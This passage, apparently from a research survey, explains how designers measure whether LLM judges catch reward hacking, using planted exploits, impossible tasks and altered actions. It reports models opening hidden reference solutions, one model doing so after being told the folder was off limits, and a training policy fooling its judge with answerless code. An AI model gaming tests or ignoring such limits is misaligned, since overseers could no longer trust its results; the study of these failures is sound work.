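A designer can measure a judge's errors only on runs whose correct verdict is known. The access-control study could calculate a true score, but few tasks allow this. A designer can also plant a loophole and record every use of it.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this in 21 text games. They gave the players a simulated file system and defined a function for each planted exploit:

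$$h(o, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if action } a \text{ after observation } o \text{ uses the exploit} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every action passes through the software around the game, which can compute $h$ without a judge. The exploits are a hidden file with the answer, a bug in the game's rules, a file that reveals the opponent's instructions and a file that can change what the opponent reads.

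*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extended the method to 89 command-line tasks. Each task's reference solution and tests were put in a folder the agent could find, and a program logged every time the agent opened one of those files. Every logged access is real, but an agent that cheats in another way counts as honest, so the recorded cheating rates are lower bounds.

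A designer can show a judge such runs without the log and count its mistakes. The *BenchShield* experiment in which a judge did worse than guessing used only 40 labeled runs, while the Terminal Bench study released 2,225.

Impossible tasks provide similar labels. Their tests contradict the written instructions, so any submission that passes must be an exploit. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used such tasks to measure how many exploits judges caught when they flagged 2% of honest passes. On one set, without seeing the models' reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86% of the exploits by gpt-oss-20b but only 61% of those by models with character training. On another set, the difference mostly disappeared when the researchers compared only tasks that every model had exploited, so the catch rate there depended more on the tasks than on which model was cheating.

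A log can show exactly which runs opened a file without showing which runs cheated. In the Terminal Bench study, a note in the folder describes what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. Opus 5 opened them in 30.7% of runs when it was given no warning. In one run, it told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The rate fell to 17.4% when the prompt included a request to avoid unintended solutions, and to zero when the prompt named the folder as off limits. Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened the files in 16.3% of runs after that last instruction. A judge that excused an openly disclosed access in the runs without a warning would be marked wrong against the log, but its verdict might be reasonable.

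Planted loopholes may also differ from natural ones. Opening a planted file leaves an obvious trace in the transcript, while the wrong index in Kimi K2.6's hinge loss was visible only on a close reading of the code. Models also respond differently to different loopholes. Of four models that Roth and colleagues compared, GLM-5.2 used the planted Terminal Bench files most often but exploited impossible tasks least often. Each of the four exploited 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks but at most 2% of EvilGenie tasks. A judge that catches planted exploits therefore still needs testing on natural ones, though one that misses them is clearly unreliable.

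### Altered actions and a judge fooled in training

Designers can also test a gate by altering submissions they know are correct. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps. Each scenario has a list of required actions that change something, such as sending an email. The verifier compares the agent's actions with the list. It requires exact matches for fixed values, such as which email the agent answers, and uses a learned judge to decide whether free text is equivalent. It also checks the order of the actions and, where it matters, their timing.

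Froger and colleagues altered the listed actions in ways that should either preserve or destroy their correctness, then checked whether the verdict changed as expected. This applies metamorphic testing to the gate itself. The tests are quick to rerun after each change, but they catch only the faults that someone has anticipated, and the altered actions may not resemble what agents really do. The team therefore also labeled 450 real runs by hand:

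| Verifier | Agreement with people | Accepted runs that were correct | Correct runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Exact checks plus judge | 98% | 99% | 95% |

Both verifiers used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. When used alone, the judge had to apply every criterion in one prompt, and almost half of the runs it accepted should have been rejected. Using exact checks for the rigid comparisons and asking the judge narrower questions reduced both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

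An early version of the combined verifier failed when Froger and colleagues used it as a training reward. In the search scenarios, the verifier checks only the agent's final message to the user, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the judge. The policy learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code that contained no answer, and the judge accepted it. Froger and colleagues then added a general check on the style of the message, which stopped the exploit in later experiments. They found the weakness by looking at what the policy submitted during training, which designers still need to do after testing and repairing a gate.
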